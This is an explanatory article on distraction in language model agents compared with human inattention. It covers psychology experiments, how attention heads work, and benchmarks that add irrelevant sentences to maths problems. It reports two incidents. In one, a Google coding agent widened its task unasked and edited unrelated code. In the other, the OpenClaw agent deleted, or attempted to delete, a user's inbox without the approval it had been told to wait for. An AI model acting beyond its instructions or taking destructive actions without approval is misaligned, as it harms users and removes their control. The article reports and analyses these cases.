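# Distraction in Language Model Agents Compared with Human Inattention

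## Human inattention and how a language model agent reads its input

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task and a record of what has happened so far, chooses an action such as opening a file or clicking a link, reads the result, and chooses again. An agent is distracted when material the task does not require changes its answer or action, and that material is called a distractor. Agents leave their tasks, repeat steps they have already taken, and break instructions that are clearly visible in their input. Several of these failures look just like human lapses from the outside, although people commonly assume that machines, unlike humans, do not lose focus on long or dull work.

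*Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) describes a case from Google, where both authors work. A coding agent was investigating a bug for a developer when it read a TODO, a comment that programmers leave in code to mark work for later. The agent tried to fix the code in question, though nobody had asked it to. It searched repeatedly through the company's code and internal documents and ended by changing a component that downloads models. When the developer challenged the change, the agent admitted that it had wrongly expanded the task.

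Detours like this occurred in a small share of the millions of sessions that Saccone and Garikapati analysed. In 13 percent of sessions, the agent encountered a comment of this type with a bug number attached. Agents acted on the comment in 6 percent of these encounters, and in 83 percent of the sessions where they acted, the developer had not asked about the bug. In about two fifths of these unprompted detours, the agent pursued a bug that engineers had already closed. After controlling for the developer, the type of task, the number of files read and several other factors, Saccone and Garikapati found that sessions with a detour took 70 percent more steps and roughly doubled the developer's waiting time. Some of that difference may arise because an agent has more chances to stray in a session that is already going badly.

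A person who strays from a task would probably say "I got distracted". When a language model agent strays, something like attention may have failed, or the agent may have misjudged what belonged to the task, continued a pattern in its record, or lacked a piece of information. Each of these calls for a different fix. The comparison with people is hard because human inattention covers several phenomena, and what engineers call attention in a language model is a formula.

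### What happens when people lose focus

The best-known experiment tests an instruction that conflicts with a habit. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) had 100 students name the ink colours of 100 colour words, none of which matched its ink. The correct answer for "red" in blue ink was "blue". The students took 110.3 seconds on average, 74 percent longer than the 63.3 seconds they needed for plain coloured squares. When 70 students instead read the words aloud and ignored the ink, the mismatched colours slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, which Stroop did not count as a reliable difference. Both tasks included an irrelevant feature, but reading is the stronger habit because adults read words all their lives and seldom name ink colours. Students who repeated the colour-naming task day after day cut their time by about a third.

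Psychologists call a test of this kind a conflict task, because the person must hold back a habitual response and give the instructed one. Bürki and Madec (2023), in *Picture-word interference in language production studies*, summarise Kane and Engle's distinction between keeping the goal of the task in mind and settling the competition between the two responses. Losing the goal produces occasional errors and a few very slow answers, while the competition slows every conflicting trial a little. Bürki and Madec add that other explanations of the same timing patterns do not involve attention.

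An action slip occurs when a person carries out a habitual action instead of the intended one, and it is an everyday counterpart to Stroop interference. Stroop reviews an 1892 study by Hugo Münsterberg, who looked at changes in small daily habits, such as taking a watch out of a pocket or dipping a pen in ink. Münsterberg concluded that a new habit can run automatically while some effect of the old one remains. The psychologists James Reason and Donald Norman later collected slips from ordinary life. These were mostly mistakes that people noticed and reported, so they are better evidence of the kinds of slip people make than of how often they make them.

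People sometimes disregard a task requirement they have understood, which Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. *Binet's Error*, an article on theories of intelligence, describes Duncan's task for measuring it. People see a rapid stream of letters and digits in pairs, and must report only the letters on one side and switch sides when a cue appears. Those who understand and remember these instructions still often fail to follow them.

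In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) taught 88 adults five rules for each of two computer tasks and corrected them until they could state every rule. They counted a rule as neglected only if the person answered fewer than a quarter of its trials correctly. By this strict criterion, the neglect rate was 28 percent, and in 65 percent of those cases the person could still state the rule at the end. Of all the human findings, this neglect of a rule the person can still state is the closest to an agent that quotes its instruction and breaks it. Earlier work by the same group had found that people neglect a rule more when the instructions contain more other rules, even when they know that the other rules will not apply in the coming block of trials.

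People detect fewer rare events as a monotonous watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines. Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with the Clock Test, in which people watch a pointer step round a dial and report an occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

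Even this textbook case of inattention may be only partly a failure of attention. Detections can drop because the observer gets worse at telling a signal from the background, wants more evidence before reporting one, or has looked away. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in a substantial number of experiments, people could still tell signals from the background but became less willing to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. That is closer to a sensible adjustment than to a lapse. The dispute dates to 1963, when two teams reached opposite conclusions, and *The vigilance decrement* treats it as still open.

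Mind-wandering is a shift of thought from the task to something else. Researchers measure it mainly by asking people about it rather than by counting errors. Bürki and Madec cite work in which the brain's electrical activity in the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second) was stronger before trials on which people later reported mind-wandering. In their own experiment, people named pictures with distracting words printed over them, and alpha activity before a trial did not predict how much the words interfered. This is weak evidence because alpha activity is a rough marker, but it suggests that mind-wandering and strong interference from a distractor can be separate problems.

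Sometimes a conspicuous stimulus draws the eyes whether or not it is relevant to the task, which psychologists call capture. The University of Illinois' *Distracted much?* describes work by Simona Buetti and Alejandro Lleras, who tracked where people looked while solving maths problems. As people worked, the researchers flashed photographs of cows, cups and other neutral things for three seconds at a time. People with easy problems looked at the photographs more than people with extremely hard ones, though many theories had predicted that harder work would make people more distractible. Paying people for good performance changed little.

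People concentrating on a demanding task can also miss things they would want to see. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked observers to count one basketball team's passes in a 75-second film, during which a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. Of 192 observers, 46 percent failed to notice the intruder, an effect called inattentional blindness. The share who noticed fell from 64 percent when observers kept a single count to 45 percent when they counted bounce passes and aerial passes separately. Observers who followed the team in black noticed the black gorilla about twice as often as those who followed the team in white, so what people noticed depended partly on what they were looking for.

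Recent work has made it less certain how much the non-noticers missed. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with about 25,000 people and a simpler display. In one, an unexpected red line appeared beside the shape that people were judging, and everyone who denied noticing anything unusual had to guess which side the line had been on. They were right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This group result does not show that any particular person saw the line, but it does show that asking people whether they noticed anything underestimates what they took in. The same warning applies to questioning machines.

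### Tokens, the loop and one attention head

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces its next token, and its context window is the maximum size of that text.

In Google's coding agent, the software around the model puts standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the developer's request into the context. The model produces one token at a time, and each token is added to the context before the model runs again. When the tokens form an action, such as a command to open a file, the software carries it out and appends the file's contents. The model then continues from the longer context. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this context to work from. (Many systems save intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but these are computed from the same text.)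 If a request drops out of the context, the model can no longer use it unless the software can retrieve it. A TODO comment inside a file reaches the model as tokens, just as the developer's request does. Special markers show where each piece of text came from, and training teaches the model to treat the sources differently, but the same network processes all of it.

Inside that network every token has a vector, a list of numbers, which the model revises layer by layer. An attention head is the part that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector *q* for the current token, and for every token it can read, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The query stands roughly for what the current position needs, the key for what a token offers, and the value for what the token hands over. For token number *j* the head multiplies query and key together,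 entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vector. This gives a score:

*s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

A function called softmax then turns the scores of all *n* tokens into shares:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

The head raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The resulting share *a*ⱼ is the attention weight of token *j*. The head's output is the average of the value vectors weighted by these shares, *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ.

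If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If a distractor that also scores 2 is added, the first token's weight drops to 40 percent, even though its score has not changed. The weights always add up to one, so whatever one token gains, the others lose. In the formula, no token that the model can read ever gets a weight of exactly zero. Sharing weight this way becomes a problem of its own in long inputs. A model has many heads across many layers, and a large weight in one head does not by itself determine the model's output.

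The way a language model reads its input has very little in common with human attention. Bürki and Madec define attention as the ability to manage thoughts and actions in order to achieve specific goals, which includes handling the competition between relevant and irrelevant stimuli. An attention head gathers information, but the model has no separate controller that holds the goal and checks the gathering against it. The goal is a stretch of tokens that competes for weight with all the other tokens. The model also does not tire. Given the same context, it computes the same next-token probabilities whether the agent has been running for a minute or a day. Between runs, it does no thinking that could drift to another subject.

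So the shared word is not evidence for or against human inattention in agents. Training could produce something that works like a controller from ordinary heads and layers, for instance heads that give more weight to tokens from the user's instructions. A long record could cause a decline that looks like fatigue but comes from the text rather than the hours worked. Writing out its reasoning can also lead a model off the subject. The architecture rules out a few explanations, such as literal tiredness, but experiments are needed to find out how agents behave.

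### Five checks for a failure

Five questions help to sort an agent's failure.

1. Was the needed information still in the context? If the software had cut it or summarised it away, the model had nothing to attend to, and the trouble is missing information.
2. Can the model report the information when asked? A correct report next to a wrong action has the shape of goal neglect. The question must not contain the answer, or the model can simply read it off.
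3. Did the model treat the distractor as relevant? Its written reasoning may show this, and so may actions aimed at the distractor. An agent that takes a stray comment for part of the job has misjudged relevance, which a fully concentrated person can do too.
4. Does a reminder restore performance? A reminder is a restatement of the task or of the current state, placed near the point where the model must act. If it helps, and the information was in the context all along, then the information was there but had too little influence.
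5. Does the failure grow with load or time, as the human one does? The direction depends on the human phenomenon. Goal neglect grows with the number of rules and the vigilance decrement with time on watch, but in Buetti and Lleras's experiment capture was weaker when the problems were very hard.

No single answer decides a case, but in the Google example the clearest evidence concerns relevance. The agent searched for the bug mentioned in the comment, found material about it and edited code, all purposeful steps toward the wrong job. Of the unprompted detours that involved open bugs, 61 percent stopped at looking the bug up and 39 percent went on to change code. Agents ignored the comment in 94 percent of encounters, so they do not respond to a TODO automatically the way readers respond to a printed word in Stroop's task.

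The developer's request was probably still in the context, since the agent could later compare its change with the job. The agent's admission is weak evidence of anything more, because the developer had just objected to the extra work and the objection supplied the answer. Saccone and Garikapati have no data on reminders, because their remedy was to remove the distractors. Other agents deleted thousands of obsolete comments from the code, and human reviewers accepted more than 95 percent of the deletions. A direct test of reminders would rerun the same sessions with the request restated just after the comment. Saccone and Garikapati also do not report whether detours become more likely as a session gets longer. Their statistical model accounts for the number of files and the step at which the comment appeared, but it estimates the effects of a detour rather than its causes.

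Misjudged relevance is therefore the best interpretation of the case, though it is provisional. It also lacks a human baseline. Saccone and Garikapati write that people easily skim past such comments, which sounds right, but they did not measure how often engineers stop to fix something nobody asked them to fix.

A second incident from 2026 looks similar but had a different result. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real inbox, the agent went ahead without approval. Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempted deletion.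 In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, which replaces an agent's long record with a summary when the context window fills.

If Yue is right, the first question settles the matter, and several of the others would have been misleading. Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, and SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes a reply that began "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply does not establish goal neglect, because the question had just put the rule back into the context, and a model with no trace of the original could have produced the same sentence. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop may not have been failed reminders either, since a reminder counts only if the model reads it before it acts, and an agent's software may hold new messages back until the current run of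 actions ends. The trouble also appeared only when the inbox was large, which on its own would look like overload.

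## Irrelevant facts added to a problem

Nobody can tell what Google's agent would have done without the TODO comment, because the session happened only once. A paired experiment allows that comparison by giving a model the same problem with and without one unneeded sentence. The drop in accuracy measures the effect of the distraction. Missing information cannot explain a new mistake, because the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer or remove any needed facts.

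Most of these experiments use arithmetic word problems, which have a single correct answer that a computer can check. The usual starting point is GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### One extra sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues introduced GSM-IC, the first widely used test of this kind, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They took 100 GSM8K problems that a model of the time could solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The inserted sentence might say how far Jeanne's neighbour rides to the bus station every day.

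Shi and colleagues varied three features of the added sentence separately. Its topic was either close to that of the problem or far from it, like somebody's shoe size. The person was either linked to a character in the problem (Jeanne's sister) or a stranger (Ada). The number either fell within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or fell far outside that range. All the combinations produced 58,052 variants, and the main experiments used a sample of 4,000.

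The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and its prompt included one worked example with the steps written out. It solved 95 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the variants, a drop of 22.6 points. Part of this drop may have occurred because the set included only problems that a model had already solved. Any solved by luck were likely to become failures after almost any change.

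Accuracy was lower when the irrelevant sentence was on the problem's own topic (63.1 percent) than when it was on another topic (80.7 percent). It was also about 8 points lower when the sentence mentioned someone linked to a character in the problem, and about 4 points lower when its number was similar in size to the problem's numbers. The model often used the irrelevant number in its calculation, but it could also go wrong without using it. In one problem, Maria buys an 8-dollar bar of soap every two months, and her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. Asked what Maria spends on soap in a year, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered 96 dollars instead of 48.

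A model can answer most variants correctly and still get many problems wrong at least once. Shi and colleagues call the share of variants answered correctly micro accuracy, and the share of problems answered correctly in every variant macro accuracy. Suppose a model faces 10 problems, each with 10 different distractors, and makes 5 errors, each on a different problem. Its micro accuracy is 95 percent, but its macro accuracy is only 50 percent. If all five errors had been on the same problem, its macro accuracy would have been 90 percent.

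On GSM-IC, code-davinci-002 had a micro accuracy of 72.4 percent but a macro accuracy of only 6 percent. Macro accuracy is so low partly because it counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every variant, and each problem had about 40 variants on average. If the model had an independent 72.4 percent chance of solving each variant, it would solve all 40 about once in 400,000 tries. It did so for 6 percent of the problems, so its errors must have been concentrated on certain problems. The result lacks a control in which each problem appears 40 times with harmless rewordings, and the model would probably have failed some problems at least once that way too.

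Shi and colleagues then told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions". This raised micro accuracy to 77.8 percent and macro accuracy to 15 percent, and did not noticeably hurt performance on ordinary problems. A worked example that itself contained an irrelevant sentence helped about as much. Taking the most common of 20 sampled answers helped more, raising micro accuracy to 88.1 percent. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7 percent of the problems, so the distractor made the model less likely to find the solution on any given try but rarely kept it from finding it at all.

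### Clauses that look like part of the sum

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote irrelevant clauses that sound as if they belong in the problem. By contrast, a sentence about a neighbour's commute is fairly easy to recognise as irrelevant to a problem about tickets. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, and added a clause that didn't affect the answer. They called the result GSM-NoOp, after the programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing.

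In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Without the clause (%) | With the clause (%) | Distraction cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
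| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

These losses are much larger than those caused by many GSM-IC sentences, although the models are newer and better at arithmetic. The first three models scored almost equally on the ordinary problems, but o1-preview lost only half as much as GPT-4o, so a high score on ordinary problems is weak evidence of resistance to distractors.

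Worked examples did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question into the prompt, all without the extra clause. Accuracy hardly changed for several models, though some weaker models improved a lot. With eight examples containing clauses that the solutions didn't use, Llama3-8B's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly. This conflicts with the GSM-IC result, where a single example of that kind helped.

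Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. These errors fit a narrower conclusion just as well, that the models had learned to turn each quantity in a word problem into an operation. For instance, they read "discount" as multiplication whatever the context, and they subtracted fruit that the text merely described as small.

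The added length might also make a problem harder. Qu and Gomes (2026) controlled for this in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They re-created GSM-NoOp, whose problems Mirzadeh's team had not released, and wrote a second set that replaced the distracting clauses with neutral descriptions of the same length, containing the same numbers. The neutral descriptions were less distracting, so what a clause seems to imply matters in addition to its length and numbers. Qu and Gomes trace the failure to the stage where the model decides which operations to perform.

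### The cat sentence

In 2025 a claim spread widely that an irrelevant fact about cats can make a model get maths problems wrong. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), the source of the claim, searched for sentences that cause errors when added to any maths problem. One model rewrote each problem up to 20 times, stopping if a second model, DeepSeek V3, gave a wrong answer. V3 did so on 574 of 1,618 problems. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, also got about 114 of the altered problems wrong.

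When the researchers checked these successes by hand, only 60 percent of the altered problems still had their original meaning. From the valid ones, they picked three sentences they could attach to any problem: advice to save a fifth of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

On 225 fresh problems, R1's error rate was 1.5 percent without the added sentences and 4.5 percent with them, or roughly ten failed problems instead of three or four. The higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. Three independent tries with a 1.5 percent risk each would produce at least one error about 4.4 percent of the time, even if the sentences had no effect. Rajeev and colleagues do not make clear whether their baseline allows for this.

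The cat sentence may not have made R1 any less accurate, although Rajeev and colleagues write in their summary that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. They also report each sentence's effect separately. If those results follow the order in which they introduce the sentences, the cat fact left R1's error rate unchanged and raised that of a smaller related model by about a quarter. The question about 175 was the most harmful, which is less surprising because it suggests an answer. There is better evidence that the added sentences make responses needlessly long. With a sentence attached, 16 percent of R1's responses and 10 percent of those from OpenAI's o1 grew to more than twice their usual length.

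### More distractors and longer reasoning

Adding only one irrelevant sentence to each problem cannot show how the harm grows as more are added. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from diagrams in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The solution follows one path through the diagram. Everything off that path is a distractor, so they could add as many distractors as they liked without changing the solution.

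On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. Step accuracy is a harsh measure, because a solution counts only if every equation in it is correct and uses quantities the model has already defined. Accuracy on the final answer also declined but stayed relatively high, so many of the failures were errors in the written working of models that could still reach the right number. Under a second measure, a solution failed if it mentioned any unneeded quantity, even though a student who works out something extra and then doesn't use it has wasted time without making a mistake.

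Yang and colleagues also describe the error rate as proportional to *m* to the power δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ rises with the number of steps. For Grok-3-Beta, they report δ as about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The second value does not fit their accuracy figures. Going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15 to the power 0.49, about 3.8, but the reported accuracies imply that it rose from 57 to 81 percent, a factor of 1.4. The general pattern, that distractors do more harm on longer problems, is safer to rely on than the formula.

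Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that giving a model more room to think can make it less likely to notice that a sentence is irrelevant. Their questions were trivial. A model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or snippets of computer code, and then has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

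Claude Opus 4 was almost perfectly accurate without extended reasoning. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with the mathematical distractors and to around 80 percent with the code. OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95 percent with the mathematical distractors. In their written reasoning, models often focused on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors.

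DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70 to 30 percent with five distractors, but the evidence that long reasoning caused the fall is weaker. Gema and colleagues did not set the reasoning length in this test. They sampled five answers per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. A model may write more when it is already confused, so confusion could explain the length. When the researchers asked for larger or smaller reasoning budgets instead, R1 showed no clear decline. Claude Opus 4 declined in both tests, so the evidence for it is stronger.

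In the Stroop task, the quick response is wrong. The counting task is almost the reverse, because the quick response is right and the error arises as the model tries to use the irrelevant facts.

A further experiment by Gema and colleagues suggests that recognising a familiar problem plays a part. They worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. One question mentioned a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to solve it. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. This is hard to explain if irrelevant text simply uses up a limited supply of attention.

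### Which effects have shrunk

Simple irrelevant sentences added to school arithmetic problems no longer reduce models' accuracy much. Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 with the hardest GSM-IC sentences, which stay on the problem's topic, use similar numbers and mention characters linked to those in the problem. Accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Philosophical musings and remarks about cognitive biases lowered accuracy on the fruit-counting task by at most about 2 points.

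Other results also suggest that unrelated text does little harm, at least when the task is easy. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to find one record among many. With unrelated filler, a Claude model, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Gemma were all close to perfect. When the other records had the same format as the correct one but concerned different people or things, Claude's score fell by 11 points, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 points. Oddly, Claude was perfect when the names were also similar, so resemblance alone does not predict how much accuracy falls.

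*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports results on BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts through long stretches of irrelevant text. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already scored so well that removing distractors could not help them. The smaller Claude Haiku's score rose from 0.196 to 0.279 when the researchers cut the input to a quarter of its length but kept the needed facts.

Added material still lowers scores on harder tasks. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran 11 existing tests with and without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 77.8 without added material, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot, and 48.0 with text that another model had written to resemble the question. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores and so exaggerate some of the differences.

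The effect of the look-alike text depended heavily on the task. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.5 points, less than a random document did. On MultihopRAG, where the model has to combine facts from supplied documents, its score fell from 84 to 33. The model is supposed to find MultihopRAG answers in the documents, but it has little reason to look in a nearby document for the solution to a competition problem.

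Smaller models remain easier to distract:

- *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors in Bengali maths problems cut the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 53.7 to 13.0 percent. Models trained for long reasoning lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens.
- In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 96.5 percent with one distractor to 80 percent with 50 on maths problems, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost only 1.5 points. More similar distractors lowered accuracy on maths and analogies but raised it by 4 points on a third task.

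The drops in accuracy in the table above are for models from 2024. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so how much a GSM-NoOp clause lowers their accuracy is unknown.

### Reasonable readers and the age of the captain

It may be reasonable for models to use every fact in a problem. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because listeners expect speakers to say only what is relevant. On this view, a solver who finds a use for every number is cooperating with the problem's writer, and an experimenter who adds irrelevant facts violates that expectation.

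This defence fits some GSM-NoOp items. One question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is 60 dollars, since donating the food does not change what it cost. Both o1 models counted only the food that the buyer would keep and answered 39. A careful person might do the same, because the word "if" ties the donation to the question. Errors on other items are harder to defend. When told that prices were 10 percent lower last year and asked what a customer should pay now, o1-preview used last year's prices. Leaving small kiwis out of a count is also hard to defend, because their size does not affect how many there are.

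Outside such tests, using all the supplied information is often a good policy, and Gema and colleagues note that this habit may be desirable. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example in which a sentence about Russia's main language helps a model with an ambiguous question, even though the sentence does not answer it. The same paper also found that models give a higher probability to any word that has appeared in the context, even a random one. A reader's expectation that the supplied information is relevant does not explain this effect.

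Children make a similar assumption. In a classic French puzzle, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. When researchers in Grenoble gave it to primary-school pupils around 1980, most calculated an age from the numbers. The usual explanation is that school had taught them an unwritten rule that a teacher's problem has an answer and the numbers in the text lead to it. The mathematician Guy Brousseau called such rules the didactic contract. The comparison with GSM-NoOp is loose because the captain problem has no answer and the right response is to refuse, whereas a GSM-NoOp problem can be solved by ignoring the irrelevant clause.

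Psychologists have also studied solvable problems that contain irrelevant information. Shi et al. cite Hoyer et al. (1979), Passolunghi et al. (1999) and Marzocchi et al. (2002) as evidence that such information can lower the accuracy of some children and even adults. Passolunghi's team studied children who were poor at word problems and Marzocchi's studied inattentive children, so those two studies' results do not describe a typical solver.

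If models err only because they trust the writer, a warning that some information may be irrelevant should restore most of the accuracy lost to distraction. In GSM-IC it restored about a quarter, both for code-davinci-002 and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Repeated sampling is also evidence against this explanation, because a reader who has settled on a sensible interpretation should keep to it, but code-davinci-002 gave both right and wrong answers to the same text. The explanation fits newer models better, since the distractors that still mislead them tend to be ones that could plausibly matter.

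Training experiments give the best evidence of where the assumption comes from. Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems without distractors, and it solved 82 percent of similar problems but only 36 percent of problems with distractors. When the same model was trained on problems full of distractors, it solved 78 percent of problems with distractors and did no worse on clean ones. For factual questions, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a model's scores by 30 to 40 percent, and that training with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10 percent. Training should not help this much if the cause is a fixed limit on attention. The models seem to have learned from clean problems that everything in a problem is relevant, much as the French pupils had.

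It is not known whether people would do better on the same problems. Rajeev and colleagues write that humans ignore the cat sentence, and Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only names change, but neither team tested this. The closest thing to a human result comes from Rajeev's team, who solved the altered problems while checking them but knew which sentences they had added. A matched baseline would give students and models both versions of each problem, with the same warning or none, and would use enough distractors per problem to calculate both GSM-IC scores. It would also need a time limit or a record of how long people took, because the extra clause in the kiwi problem may make people read it twice and answer more slowly instead of making errors.

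## How irrelevant words change the answer inside the network

Word problems show that an irrelevant sentence can cause a mistake, but not where in the network the mistake arises. To find out, researchers use much simpler prompts, in which the model only has to supply the next word. For example, "The capital of Germany is" should lead to "Berlin". If the prompt begins with "Computers are useful.", the right answer is still "Berlin", but the model may support it less strongly.

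Support here means a logit, the score a model computes for each token in its vocabulary before it produces the next one. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The correct token is called the gold token, and the gold-logit shift is its logit with the extra sentence minus its logit without it. If the logit of "Berlin" falls by 1.1 while that of "Munich" stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" against "Munich" fall to about a third of what they were, because *e* to the power 1.1 is about 3. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so they would not change if every logit fell by 1.1.

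### Words that become likelier because they appeared

Most simply, an extra word in the context makes the model more likely to produce that word. *Llama See, Llama Do* calls this contextual entrainment. In its experiments, five models completed sentences about capitals, currencies, fruit colours and similar facts after reading a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word. The token from the context became more likely in all five, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

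Those factors multiply very small probabilities. On questions about capitals, putting one random word in front of the question raised that word's own probability from about 0.003 to 0.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, while the probability of the right capital fell from 82 to 74 percent. The random word was the only context, so a gain by some other added word can't account for the eight-point drop. Entrainment does occur, but the copied word's gain explains very little of this loss.

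*Llama See, Llama Do* also describes an automatic search for a small set of heads whose removal would weaken the copied token relative to the right one. For capitals, the search picked 36 of Llama's 1,024 heads. When the context mentioned a wrong capital, that city ranked about 38th on average among all possible next tokens. With the 36 heads switched off, it fell to about 1,290th, not far from about 1,757th without the distractor. The right capital ranked first on average throughout, so these distractors changed the probabilities but usually not the answer.

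The search returned a different set of heads for each kind of fact, but this is weak evidence that each kind has its own copying mechanism, because repeated searches on the same facts about capitals produced sets that overlapped by only 32 to 55 percent. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found a large set of heads shared across kinds of fact. They chose 80 heads using a mixture of 19 kinds of fact. Switching these off countered the distractor about as well as switching off 80 heads chosen for the specific kind of fact. Of the 80 heads chosen from the mixture, 75 had also turned up in at least one search on a single kind of fact.

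Removing the copying does not restore most of the lost accuracy. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied the repetition of whole sentences. Across six small models, a true but unhelpful sentence lowered accuracy on factual questions from 77.5 to 60.7 percent. Switching off the copying heads for each kind of fact removed nearly all the extra tendency to repeat the sentence, yet accuracy rose only to 62.1 percent. This result is hard to interpret because switching off those heads also lowered accuracy by almost 7 points when there was no distractor. Switching off a smaller set of shared heads reduced that loss and removed about half of the extra tendency to repeat, but accuracy with the distractor still reached only 64.5 percent.

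### Six contexts for one question

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigate why the right answer loses support when the context contains no rival answer. They illustrate the problem by putting different sentences before "The capital of Germany is".

| Type of context | Text before the question | Gold-logit shift for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
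| Related fact | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random word | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Short irrelevant sentence | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Longer irrelevant sentence | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| False statement | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

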